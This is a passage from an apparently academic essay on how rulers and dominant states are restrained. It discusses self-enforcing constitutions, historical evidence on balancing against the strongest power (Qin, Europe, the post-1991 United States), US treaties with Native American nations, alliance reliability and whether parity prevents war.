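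A constitution can also make breaking the rules less tempting. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a constitution must lower the stakes of politics as well as create focal points. They examine the American rule that the government must pay for private property it takes. A landowner who knows that a hostile government cannot seize his estate without paying has less reason to finance a coup against it. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* describes the opposite case, where people who feel threatened by a regime support unconstitutional action to stop it.

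In the cost version of the claim, a well-known rule raises *p*, the chance of punishment, because it helps people act together. Lower stakes reduce *g*, the gain from breaking the rule. But a constitution can supply little of *c*, the harm that resistance would do to the sovereign, which has to come from people whose support he needs or who could overthrow him.

### People whose refusal matters

If joint resistance failed in Weingast's game, leaving each group with a payoff of 1 instead of 7, both would always submit, even if they agreed on which clause the sovereign had broken. The army puzzle therefore depends on whether the sovereign can rely on his soldiers to defeat everybody else.

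Soldiers and officials can also resist. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) point out that rulers need administrators to carry out their orders. An administrator given an illegal order may suffer for obeying it if the ruler falls, or for refusing if the ruler survives. Suppose an officer would lose 3 by refusing if the ruler stays, and 10 by obeying if the ruler falls. He should refuse if he thinks the chance of a fall is more than 3 in 13, or about 23 percent. The ruler's survival depends on what the other officers do, so each has to guess how the rest will act. A clear law can help them, for the same reason that it helps groups of citizens.

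A ruler may even benefit from making himself vulnerable. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers a leader who needs supporters to win power and promises to reward them afterwards. Once he has won, he would gain by breaking that promise. He can recruit more supporters if he gathers them in a court, where they would learn if he cheated one of them and could depose him together. Because he still needs supporters, he gives up some of the immunity that would make it hard for Hobbes's agent with irresistible power to make credible promises.

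This restraint protects only those who can hurt the ruler or who have allies that can. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that the American constitution was self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery. The 1790 census counted almost 700,000 enslaved people in the United States. Slaveholders and militias could crush their revolts, and the Constitution required the return of those who escaped to another state. Enslaved people were in a position close to that of group A when B expects never to change places with it, although the conflict over slavery later divided the free citizens.

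Hobbes argued that a crowd in which each person follows his own judgment cannot protect itself, and concluded that it needs a single ruler with the power to compel obedience. Weingast agrees that this is a problem but rejects Hobbes's solution. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, challenge the common assumption that law requires a government able to enforce it. They describe a legal order that ordinary citizens uphold by withdrawing their cooperation together. This agrees with Hampton's reading of Hobbes, in which a sovereign's power consists of his subjects' obedience, and adds an account of when they would stop obeying.

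A balance among states usually involves a handful of governments with their own armies and diplomats. Inside a state, the people who could check the ruler may number in the millions, but most of them are weak and know little about each other's plans. Whether their numbers help depends on how many of them must act. If ten groups each have an independent 90 percent chance of resisting and success requires all ten, they succeed about 35 percent of the time. If any six are enough, they almost always succeed. A ruler who needs most of the country to cooperate is therefore much easier to restrain than one who can govern with a single loyal regiment and oil income.

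### Branches that collude

Madison's scheme depends on office-holders caring about the powers of their own branch, but they may care more about their party. In 1788 the United States had no organised national parties. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that Congress and the president compete when different parties control them, and that much of this rivalry disappears when one party controls both. Members of Congress who expect a president of their own party to help them win re-election may gain more by letting him exceed his powers than by defending those of Congress.

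Weingast's game also describes this temptation if A is the opposition and B is a legislature whose leaders share the spoils. B does better by acquiescing for as long as it expects to stay in favour. Regular elections make continued favour less certain, since legislators who let a friendly president ignore the law may later face a hostile president with the same powers. Elections have this effect only if legislators believe the next one will be free. Montesquieu similarly predicted that the English constitution would perish when the legislature became more corrupt than the executive.

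*Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk, 2019) studies elites who must deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to punish defectors in their own ranks. For instance, merchants who all promise to withhold loans from a lawless king may need a court to punish anyone who secretly lends to him, but the king controls the court.

Separated powers still help when officials can collude. A president who wants to rule unlawfully must win over more people if judges serve for life and states have their own police. He must offer each of them something, and any one of them can warn the public. This makes abuse harder but still possible, especially when a single party holds most of the offices.

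### Disagreement about what counts as abuse

Weingast's game assumes that both groups recognise an abuse, but in politics they often disagree about what counts as one. One group may see the arrest of a newspaper editor as an attack on liberty while the other sees it as the lawful punishment of a traitor, and the sovereign will encourage the second view. Wealth, religion and party loyalty affect how people judge the same act, and people can honestly disagree about what constitutional phrases such as "due process" mean.

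A ruler can also encroach in small steps. If a group loses 1 by resisting and only 0.5 from each encroachment, no single encroachment is worth resisting, even if the group is certain of help. After twelve steps, it has lost the full 6. It can avoid this only by treating an early step as a warning of later ones and persuading others to do the same while the harm still looks trivial. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of all democratic constitutions fail within sixteen years, so citizens evidently often do not manage to coordinate, or do not want to.

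Simple rules are easier to defend than vague ones. Citizens can tell without a lawyer whether a president has stayed beyond his second term, but not whether he has used his emergency powers excessively. Even a simple rule may fail if a court friendly to the president reinterprets it. Some citizens will believe the court and others will not, so those who would have resisted can no longer be confident that the rest will join them.

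## The historical record: do weaker states combine against the strongest?

In Weingast's model, citizens fail to restrain a ruler when each waits for the others to act, and states that face a rising power have the same difficulty. Before historians can count how often states overcome it, they have to decide what to count. A system may stay balanced even if no state tries to balance it, and states may form a coalition against the strongest power and lose. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) therefore separated theories about how power ends up distributed from theories about why states oppose one another. He thought the four books he was reviewing gave strong reasons to doubt that equilibrium is the normal condition of international politics.

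### Eight systems outside modern Europe

Balance-of-power theory grew out of European history, so European history cannot show that it holds elsewhere. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) collected eight case studies in *The Balance of Power in World History* to test whether it does. Two cover the rise of Rome, and the others cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

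They counted a state as balancing only if it acted to check the strongest state in the system, not if it resisted a weaker but nearer enemy. A state could balance by making alliances, arming, or copying the methods that had made the strongest state strong. They defined hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, so it could cover more or less of a system.

In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined more than 2,000 years of history and found that one state came to dominate in case after case. Because dominance alone might not refute the theory, they also asked whether states had tried to resist and been overwhelmed. Taking both questions together, they found no general tendency towards balance.

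The case studies refute the claim that balances always form, but they can't show how often balances fail, because the editors did not choose the eight systems at random. The chapters began as papers for a workshop on hierarchy and balance, and conquering empires leave more records than small states that coexisted uneventfully for three centuries.

Resistance could also succeed with very few participants. Persia's invasion of Greece in 480 BC failed, though few of the several hundred Greek cities resisted it. The victors' monument at Delphi names only 31 peoples who fought, while Argos stayed neutral and Thebes joined the Persians.

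Around 200 BC, resistance to one great power helped create a greater one. Rhodes and Pergamon feared the kings of Macedon and Syria and asked Rome for help. Rome defeated both kings within about a dozen years, and the Greeks then had nobody left to call on against Rome. Kaufman and colleagues think this mistake is easy to make because a distant power looks less dangerous than a slightly weaker one next door.

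### How Qin defeated its rivals one by one

In the fourth century BC, seven large states divided most of what is now northern and central China. Qin, the westernmost, lay behind mountains and the fortified Hangu Pass. From 356 BC its minister Shang Yang registered households, gave farmers land in return for taxes and military service, and awarded soldiers ranks based on how many enemies they killed. Some of Qin's rivals tried to copy these reforms, but nobles in the other states had a great deal to lose from them. In Chu, nobles had killed the reforming minister Wu Qi in 381 BC as soon as the king who protected him died. Qin's next ruler had Shang Yang killed too, but kept his reforms.

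Chinese diplomats called an alliance of the states that lay from north to south against Qin *vertical*, and an alliance between one of those states and Qin *horizontal*. In 318 BC five states attacked Qin in a vertical alliance and failed. Two years later Qin conquered Shu, in present-day Sichuan, and gained rich farmland that most of its rivals could not reach. In 313 BC a Qin envoy, Zhang Yi, offered Chu 600 li of territory (a li was about 400 metres) if it would break with its ally Qi. According to the *Records of the Grand Historian*, written some two centuries later, the king of Chu broke the alliance, and Zhang Yi then claimed to have offered six li. Chu attacked Qin alone and lost.

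Coalitions sometimes worked. Between 298 and 296 BC, Qi, Han and Wei broke through the pass and made Qin return land. But Qi was also ambitious, and it alarmed its neighbours by annexing the state of Song in 286 BC. Yan then organised a coalition, which included Qin, that overran nearly all of Qi, the state best placed to hold Qin back.

In 260 BC Qin destroyed the main army of Zhao, but other states could still check it. Chu and Wei rescued the Zhao capital three years later, and in 247 BC a prince of Wei led five states to a victory that drove Qin's army back to the Hangu Pass. Qin then paid agents to spread the rumour that the prince wanted the throne, and the king of Wei dismissed him. The last coalition failed in 241 BC. Between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered its six rivals one at a time. Qi fell last. It had stood aside for decades, and its chief minister, bribed by Qin, advised the king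 not to prepare for war.

Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on China for Kaufman and colleagues, argues that a state can exploit the difficulties of a coalition formed against it. The state can offer one member a profit and bribe the officials of another. The Qin dynasty collapsed within fifteen years, but the Han dynasty soon ruled the same territory, so the old balance did not return.

### Europe since 1495

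No state in modern Europe conquered all its rivals as Qin did in China. To test whether coalitions were the reason, Jack Levy and William Thompson (2005) compared the military strength of the leading land power with the alliances that other great powers made against it between 1495 and 1999. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) summarizes the finding that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony, but not against weaker leaders. In the 2005 study, the dividing line was a leader with about a third of the great powers' combined military strength.

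The American historian Paul Schroeder studied much of the same history and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), he argued that European states had balanced much less often than theorists assumed. Many joined the stronger side. Others hid, by declaring neutrality or hoping the danger would pass, as Prussia did between 1795 and 1806 while France defeated Austria in three wars. Some tried to manage the threat through shared rules, which he called transcending, as the great powers did after 1815. By 1812 Austria and Prussia were supplying troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia. The coalition that finally defeated him formed after he had lost most of his army there.

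Part of the disagreement comes from what each side counted. In 1805 Britain, Austria and Russia fought France together, while Prussia stayed neutral and Bavaria joined Napoleon. This counts as a success for the theory if the test is whether a coalition formed. Counted state by state, three balanced, one stayed out and one joined the strongest, and each small German state added to the list lowers the proportion that balanced. Levy and Thompson counted only great powers. Schroeder included the small states, which had the most to fear but the least effect on the outcome.

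Europe also had outside help that the Chinese states lacked. The German historian Ludwig Dehio pointed out that whenever one state threatened to dominate the continent, powers at its edge, such as Britain, Russia and later the United States, joined the struggle. But a power at the edge can also end a balance, as Qin did from the western rim of the Chinese system and Rome did from the western rim of the Greek one. Nobody beyond them was strong enough to interfere. Levy and Thompson themselves judged that the European arrangements of the last five centuries probably do not generalise to other systems.

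### Armies, navies and distance

Britain had the strongest navy for most of the nineteenth century, yet the other great powers never united against it. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, argued that this was normal for a leading sea power. A large army can cross a border, seize land and replace a government. A leading sea power has a small army and wants access to markets, so other great powers may resent its terms of trade without fearing for their territory. They may also want it as an ally against a neighbour with a large army.

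In "Balancing on Land and at Sea" (2010), Jack Levy and William Thompson used five centuries of alliances to test whether great powers combine against the strongest state. Coalitions against the leading land power were frequent in Europe, but those against the leading sea power were much rarer. As naval strength became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

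Levy and Thompson's results support Walt's view that a state's ability to invade matters more than its total strength. They do not show that sea powers behave well. Levy and Thompson studied how *great powers* respond to a sea power, which is little evidence of how safe anyone else is. Britain ruled a quarter of the world's land at the height of its empire, and Indians and Zulus had good reason to fear its small army.

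Distance seems to protect weaker states in some periods and not in others. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography across their eight cases. The Aegean was a serious obstacle to Persia, but the Romans turned the whole Mediterranean into a supply route. The protection probably depends on how far an army can travel and still fight, and ships, railways and aircraft have repeatedly changed that distance.

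### Counting by strength or by threat

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt examined 36 Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979 and the 86 decisions by governments to join them. He asked whether each government had sided with or against the state that threatened it most. Governments sided against that state far more often than with it, and the few that sided with it were mostly weak and exposed. In February 1958, for instance, Egypt and Syria merged under Gamal Abdel Nasser, who was enormously popular across the Arab world. Iraq and Jordan, whose kings he threatened, formed their own federation two weeks later.

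Kaufman and colleagues would not count most of these decisions, because Egypt could not have dominated the world, or even the region against the wishes of the superpowers. They define allying with the strongest power against a local enemy as bandwagoning, while Walt calls it balancing. The following table applies both definitions to four decisions. The classifications are partly interpretation, as in any dataset.

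| Decision | Judged by who was strongest | Judged by who was most threatening |
|---|---|---|
| Yan attacks Qi with Qin's help, 284 BC | Balancing if Qi was the strongest state, bandwagoning if Qin was | Balancing, since Qi had invaded Yan thirty years earlier |
| Russia allies with Napoleon, 1807 | Bandwagoning | Bandwagoning |
| Japan allies with the United States, 1951 | Bandwagoning | Balancing against the Soviet Union and China |
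| Jordan signs a defence pact with Egypt, 1967 | Neither, since nobody involved could dominate the system | Balancing against Israel, or bandwagoning with Egypt |

Only one of the four decisions has the same clear label in both columns. Jordan's is hard to classify even by Walt's definition. King Hussein feared Israel, but he also feared that Nasser's supporters would overthrow him if he stayed out of the coming war. A researcher has to decide which fear was greater, and most of the evidence dates from after the decision.

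A count of alliances also leaves out threats that never led to an alliance. If a government quietly gives in to a stronger neighbour's demand about a border or a river, no alliance forms and the case is not counted. The high rate of resistance that Walt found is therefore probably an overestimate. The same problem affects any study that starts from a list of alliances.

### Coordination and the point of no return

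As the strongest state grows, it can become much harder to resist well before resistance is impossible. Suppose it holds 40 percent of all power and four others hold 15 percent each. Any three of them together hold 45 percent, enough to outweigh it. If each is 80 percent likely to join a coalition, and they decide independently, at least three will join about 82 percent of the time. Now suppose the strongest state grows to 44 percent, leaving the others with 14 percent each. Three of them hold only 42 percent, so all four must join, which happens about 41 percent of the time. The four-point gain halves the chance of a sufficient coalition, although the strongest state still holds less than half of all power.

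Real governments do not decide independently. Each of the four will be less willing to join once it knows that a single refusal ruins the plan, so the true chance at 44 percent is probably lower than 41 percent. A treaty that commits them in advance would raise that chance. The strongest state now needs to buy off only one member instead of two.

How quickly a system reaches this point depends partly on whether conquest strengthens the conqueror. Gilpin assumes that an empire loses strength with distance, and Kaufman and colleagues add that this loss depends on its administration. A conqueror who can register, tax and recruit the people he has defeated, as Qin could, fights the next war with a larger army. An empire that has to put down a revolt in each new province gains much less. Attachment to a local identity can therefore protect states that have not yet been invaded, because rebellions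 elsewhere keep the conqueror busy.

Nobody knows in advance when a dominant state will become too strong for the others to stop. Qin's rivals won a major battle in 247 BC and had disappeared as independent states 26 years later. European great powers began to combine at Levy and Thompson's threshold of about a third, which by the arithmetic above leaves some margin. A ruler who waits until the danger is obvious to everyone may have used up that margin.

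### The United States after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no rival of comparable strength. Waltz expected this to be brief. He had written that hegemony had led to balance throughout known history, and in 2000 he called the state of international politics "unnatural". He argued that dominant powers exhaust themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and that even if they behave with moderation, weaker states worry about how they will behave later. Christopher Layne, another realist, forecast in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that new great powers would restore a multipolar world between 2000 and 2010.

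No alliance against the United States had formed by 2010. Its allies kept their treaties with it, and several former members of the Soviet alliance joined NATO. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *World Out of Balance* (2008) that the American lead was too large for others to oppose. According to Ikenberry, the United States accounted for roughly 80 percent of the world's spending on military research and development at the end of the 1990s. Brooks and Wohlforth added that any challenger in Europe or Asia would alarm its own neighbours long before it could match the United States. China, for example, has fought its neighbours India, Russia, Japan and Vietnam within the past century.

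Brooks and Wohlforth's idea that balancing stops once the leading state's advantage passes a threshold is a plausible explanation for why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991, but so are the others. The United States was a sea power, which would be enough to explain the lack of resistance for Levy and Thompson. It was far away and did not seem to want its allies' territory, which would be enough for Walt. A coalition would also have been difficult to organise. Since each of these conditions predicts that nobody would resist, we cannot tell from the lack of resistance which of them mattered. The period therefore does little to support the threshold idea, because it is a single case and the size of the American lead was not its only unusual feature.

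Waltz's defenders can point out that China increased its military spending every year from the mid-1990s, and that by the 2020s many scholars counted it as a second great power. But China's economy also grew enormously, and richer countries tend to buy more weapons, so it is difficult to tell how much of the increase was a response to American power.

### Does soft balancing count?

Some scholars thought states were already resisting the United States in other ways. In articles published in 2005, Robert Pape and T. V. Paul described what they called *soft balancing*, in which states use diplomacy, international institutions and economic measures to delay or frustrate a stronger state's policies without challenging its military superiority. Pape expected it to be a first step that could lead to real alliances. Paul thought states choose it when a powerful state's behaviour worries them but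 does not yet threaten their sovereignty.

Their main example was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. France, Germany and Russia opposed it in the United Nations, and on 1 March the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkey. In the same issue of the journal, Brooks and Wohlforth objected that ordinary motives explain such behaviour at least as well. Russia sold weapons to China and built a reactor in Iran because its factories needed customers. Governments also oppose a policy because they think it unwise or because their voters do. In Turkey, 264 members voted to admit the troops, 250 voted against and 19 abstained, leaving the motion three votes short of the majority it needed. That result is hard to interpret as a national strategy against American power.

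Also in 2005, Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander looked for the traditional signs of balancing, such as rising defence budgets and new alliances, and did not find them among the major powers they thought should have been most worried. They called soft balancing "identical to traditional diplomatic friction". One way to tell the two apart is to check whether a government resists the United States on everything or only where it disagrees. Germany refused to take part in the Iraq war but had thousands of soldiers in Afghanistan alongside the Americans, which looks more like friction than balancing.

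The label matters less if the question is how much the opposition hindered the United States. Turkey's refusal forced it to abandon its northern invasion route, and most of the allies who had paid for the Gulf War of 1991 paid little or nothing for this one. The invasion still began on 20 March. In the cost version's terms, the opponents raised *c*, but not above what the American government expected to gain. Nexon accepted that balancing can take non-military forms but preferred to drop the words "hard" and "soft". He thought that even a wider definition would not reconcile balance-of-power theory with the evidence against it.

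### American coercion since 2025

In 2025 the United States began to threaten its allies as well as its rivals. President Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world, said he wanted to acquire Greenland from Denmark, and suggested that Canada should become an American state. Geography did not change and the distribution of military power changed little, but other governments had reason to revise their view of American intentions. This episode comes closer to a test of Walt's theory than anything in the previous thirty years.

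China retaliated in April 2025 by raising its tariffs on American goods to 125 percent, against an American rate of 145, and restricting exports of several rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and that China refines almost alone. In May both governments cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points. The European Union, whose economy is about as large as China's, prepared retaliation but suspended it, and in July it accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports to the United States. Its trade commissioner defended the agreement partly by arguing that Europe's security and Ukraine were also at stake. Japan accepted a similar tariff and promised 550 billion dollars of investment.

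Dependence on American protection, rather than economic size, helps explain the difference between China and the European Union. Europe had a war on its border and could not do without that protection, while China could. Countervailing force depends on how much each side needs the other, and an ally may be easier to coerce than a rival because it has more to lose from a quarrel. China also acted alone, so it had no coalition to hold together. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together instead of bargaining with great powers one by one. They have the same problem as Qin's neighbours, since each can hope for better terms by settling first.

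In *By Land or by Sea*, Sarah Paine (2025), a historian of grand strategy, contrasts a continental outlook, in which power comes from land, with a maritime one. She writes that continental hegemons such as China and Russia want to divide the world into large spheres of influence. If Levy and Thompson are right, the United States escaped opposition because it behaved like a maritime power. An American government that demanded territory from its allies would lose some of that protection, whatever the size of its navy.

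The evidence so far is ambiguous. In June 2025 the members of NATO promised to raise defence and related spending to 5 percent of national income by 2035. They may have been obeying Trump, who had demanded the increase, or they may have feared Russia or wanted to prepare for doing without American help. The weapons the Europeans buy would be better evidence of their motives than the amount they spend. Buying American aircraft, which need American spare parts and software, would suggest that a country expects to keep relying on the United States. If it wanted to be able to refuse American demands, it would need weapons it could keep using after a quarrel.

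## The historical record: treaties and peace between unequal states

States often fail to unite against the strongest power in time, so weaker states have to rely on that power's promises. United States treaties with Native American nations include many promises that became a burden to the United States after those nations could no longer retaliate.

### Treaties with Native American nations

The newly independent United States had little money and hardly any army, and it feared that Native nations would side with a European power. Buying land by treaty was cheaper than seizing it. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote that the country would rather send troops against settlers who intruded on Native land than risk an Indian war for their sake.

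*Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how, in the 1780s, General Josiah Harmar evicted settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to the tribes, only for more to arrive. By 1786 the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Shawnee and several other nations had formed an alliance in response. The tribes were able to retaliate, but the United States failed to keep its promise because it was too weak to control its own citizens.

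Over the next century, the United States became much stronger than the tribes. To find out how this affected the treaties, Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, digitised almost 600 documents from 1784 to 1911, including some that Congress rejected. He used software to measure how similar their wording was, and found that the main differences fell along a single scale, from lenient terms to demands for a great deal of land and resources.

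Spirling found that the terms of United States treaties with American Indian tribes began to get worse for the tribes in the 1820s, as the United States gained economic and military strength and the tribes lost it. The terms changed little in 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with the tribes, although historians often treat that year as the turning point. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling 2014), a summary of the study, concludes that specific institutions make little difference to the weaker party when the other side's power is overwhelming.

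That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The reform of 1871 gave the House of Representatives more influence over Indian affairs, but the tribes had no votes in either house. A reform that gave them a veto might have mattered more. Settlers also wanted more land in the same decades, so the United States had more to gain as its power grew. Most Native communities in Michigan refused to move west in the 1830s and managed to stay, probably in part because settlers wanted their land less than they wanted land in Georgia.

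Spirling measured the terms of new agreements, and a government can drive a harder bargain without breaking an old one. The taking of the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, is a clearer case of breach. After a war in which the Lakota forced the army to abandon several forts, the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868 guaranteed them the hills and required three-quarters of their adult men to sign any further sale of land. In 1874 an army expedition reported gold, and miners rushed in. The army defeated the Lakota in the war that followed, Congress threatened to stop their food rations, and officials collected signatures from about a tenth of the men. Congress took the hills in 1877. Plains Humanities lists this among the cases in which the United States obtained consent by fraud and duress. Gold had made the land more valuable, and the Lakota had lost the power that won them the treaty.

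The law of 1871 ended treaty-making, but American Indian's *1871* notes that Congress agreed to honour about 368 treaties it had already ratified. The Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress could override them whenever it chose. Even so, federal courts have enforced several of them against American interests. In 1974 a judge held that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half of the salmon catch in their traditional fishing areas. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than 100 million dollars for the Black Hills, but the Lakota refused the money because they wanted the land. In 2020 the Court ruled that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a Creek reservation.

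No tribe could have forced the United States to accept these rulings, so they are evidence against the strict version of the claim and for the plural one. But they came generations after the United States had taken most of the land, when keeping the old promises required it to give up much less.

### Broken alliances

An alliance treaty usually becomes a burden when an ally goes to war. Using detailed data on commitments made between 1816 and 1944, Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states honoured about 75 percent of those that war brought into effect. She reasoned that governments give something up to form an alliance, so they rarely join one that they expect to betray. She therefore expected most violations to come from states that lose little by breaking their word, or from changes after the signing.

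Leeds found that states were more likely to break an alliance commitment if their power or policymaking process had changed since they signed. Major powers violated alliances more often than minor ones, and non-democracies more often than democracies. Leeds argues that major powers and non-democracies lose less by breaking a commitment. A major power, for example, can more easily manage without the ally it has let down. This supports the version of the claim that says states are restrained by what they would lose. However, either a rise or a fall in power can lead to a violation, since a state that has grown stronger may no longer need its ally and one that has grown weaker may be unable to help.

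Later research casts doubt on the 75 percent figure. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann 2018) extended the period to 2003 and found that states honoured only half of their commitments overall, and about 41 percent of those in defence pacts. By the same method, the United States had fulfilled none of its alliance commitments since 1945.

Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, argues that counts of how often allies keep their promises make alliances look worse than they are. An alliance enters the data only if a war breaks out, so one that deters every attack for fifty years never counts as a success. An ally must also join the fighting to count as reliable. In 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan, the United States sent warships and escorted supply convoys but did not fight China. Storm questions whether that was a broken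 promise.

Researchers also disagree about whether democracies are more reliable allies. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* attributes reliability to a state's strategic situation and its opportunities to renege, and finds that its form of government matters little. If this is right, Leeds's result for democracies may reflect their location and adversaries.

### Do the terms of a ceasefire matter?

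If only power restrained states, the wording of an agreement would not affect how long it lasted. Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) tests this on ceasefires between states after the Second World War. It uses hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that peace will break down at each point in time, given that it has lasted until then. The analysis controls for how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was, and the two sides' relative strength.

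Ceasefires with stronger provisions lasted longer. The useful measures included demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeepers, and joint commissions to settle disputes. A demilitarised zone makes a surprise attack harder, and a commission can establish, before either side retaliates, that a border shooting was an accident.

Fortna's result counts against the claim that agreements merely reflect the balance of power. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a dominant actor is restrained only by what it expects to gain or lose, because several of these measures work by changing those expectations, as when a third party guarantees an agreement by promising countervailing force.

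Governments that already want peace may be more willing to accept demilitarised zones, and statistical controls cannot fully account for this. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen found in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005) that ceasefires were more likely to fail if outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop fighting. Outsiders can help keep a peace that both sides want but seem less able to create one.

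### Three agreements after the balance changed

Individual agreements show more of what changed between signing and breach. The table compares three agreements that were still in effect when the distribution of power changed.

| Agreement | What it required | What the weaker side could do at the start | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush-Bagot, 1817 | The United States and Britain keep only a few small armed ships on the Great Lakes | Britain could send the Royal Navy against American ports | The United States far outgrew Canada | Still in force |
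| ABM Treaty, 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union limit their defences against long-range missiles | The Soviet Union could match an American build-up | The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | Russia, the United States and Britain respect Ukraine's borders and do not use force against it | Ukraine could delay giving up the nuclear weapons on its soil | The last warheads left in 1996, and Russia's economy later recovered | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded in 2022 |

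The Rush-Bagot agreement has lasted two centuries, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that a strong state can keep its word. Breaking it would gain the United States very little, because American forces could enter Canada by land. Both sides went on building forts near the border after 1817. In 1864, after Confederate agents had used Canada as a base for raids, the United States gave notice that it would end the agreement, but it withdrew the notice the following year. The two governments have also loosened the naval limits by consent, for example to allow armed training ships during the Second World War. For much of the nineteenth century, the Royal Navy gave the United States a reason to be careful. Since then, trade and friendly relations explain the agreement's survival at least as well as restraint does.

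The ABM Treaty was meant to keep the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's missiles, because a country that could stop incoming missiles might feel safe enough to strike first. When President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal in December 2001, Russia was much poorer than the Soviet Union had been, but it still had thousands of nuclear warheads. It could have destroyed the United States, but it had no believable way to punish this decision. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, and Russia abandoned another arms treaty, START II, which had never entered into force.

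A shift in power is only one possible explanation for the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. North Korea had fired a missile over Japan in 1998, and many Republicans had long wanted missile defences. The United States left under a clause that allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice, so it did not break the treaty. The Soviet Union had broken it when the two countries were near parity, by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and admitted the violation in 1989.

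The Budapest Memorandum comes closest to the commitment problem in the shifting-power model. Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons it could not easily get back, in return for promises about the distant future. The American realist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia might one day try to reconquer it. But Moscow controlled the launch systems, and Ukraine would have needed money and time to make the weapons usable, probably under heavy foreign pressure. So it is uncertain how much deterrence Ukraine gave up.

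Power alone does not explain when Russia broke its promise either. Ukraine was much weaker than Russia throughout, yet Russia seized none of its territory for almost twenty years. Russia annexed Crimea weeks after protests drove out a president friendly to Moscow, which changed what Russia stood to lose by waiting. The United States and Britain had not promised to defend Ukraine. They imposed sanctions and later sent weapons, but Russia either did not expect this response or was willing to accept it.

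The 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe between them, survived a shift in power for a different reason. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* records that the agreement held even after explorers found that Spain had received far more of the Americas. It attributes this partly to the pope, who could threaten excommunication, and to two monarchies that cared more about their legitimacy than about the balance of power. Portugal also could not afford another war, and Spain, the stronger party, had little reason to break a treaty that favoured it. In 1580 the Spanish king took the Portuguese crown with the help of an army.

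### Does parity bring peace?

If rough parity restrains states, one might expect it to keep them at peace. Stuart Bremer tested this in *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) using yearly data on pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, more than 200,000 cases. He compared how often wars began between neighbours and distant states, allies and non-allies, democracies and non-democracies, and equal and unequal states.

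In "Dangerous Dyads" (1992), Stuart Bremer compared pairs of states and found that sharing a border did the most to raise the likelihood of war. Pairs without an alliance were also much more likely to fight. Relative power had a smaller effect, with war less likely when one side had an overwhelming advantage, which Bremer defined as about ten times the other's capabilities. This finding is difficult to reconcile with the idea that a balance keeps the peace between two states. A balance-of-power theorist might reply that Bremer looked at one pair at a time, whereas the theory concerns whole systems, where a third state can join the weaker side.

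Power-transition studies, based on Organski's theory, concentrate on the strongest states. In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler found that the leading contenders fought major wars only when one was overtaking another, and that about half of these transitions led to war. Kim's *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* (1992) extended the theory to 1648–1815, before industrialization could explain why some states grew faster than others. He measured each great power's strength by its army, navy and population, and added the support it could expect from allies.

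Great-power war was most likely when the two sides were about equal. Other things being equal, Kim's model puts the probability of war at about 62 percent when the weaker side has 15 percent of the stronger side's strength, and at about 96 percent when they are level. The first figure is high because the great powers of that period fought each other so often. Kim left out Austria and Prussia, which took part in several of the wars, because he lacked data on their sea power. His cases are also not independent, since most of the ten pairs of states he counts for 1800 to 1815 were involved in the same wars with Napoleon.

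The best-known figure in this debate comes from a project at Harvard's Belfer Center led by the political scientist Graham Allison. It identified sixteen cases in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. These cases cannot show how much parity adds to the danger of war, because they include no rivalries in which the leader stayed far ahead.

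### Power compared with possessions

In *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), Robert Powell proposed a way to resolve the disagreement over whether parity or preponderance is more dangerous. He argued that the danger of war depends on the gap between what a state has and what it could expect to win by fighting, not on either distribution of power in itself.

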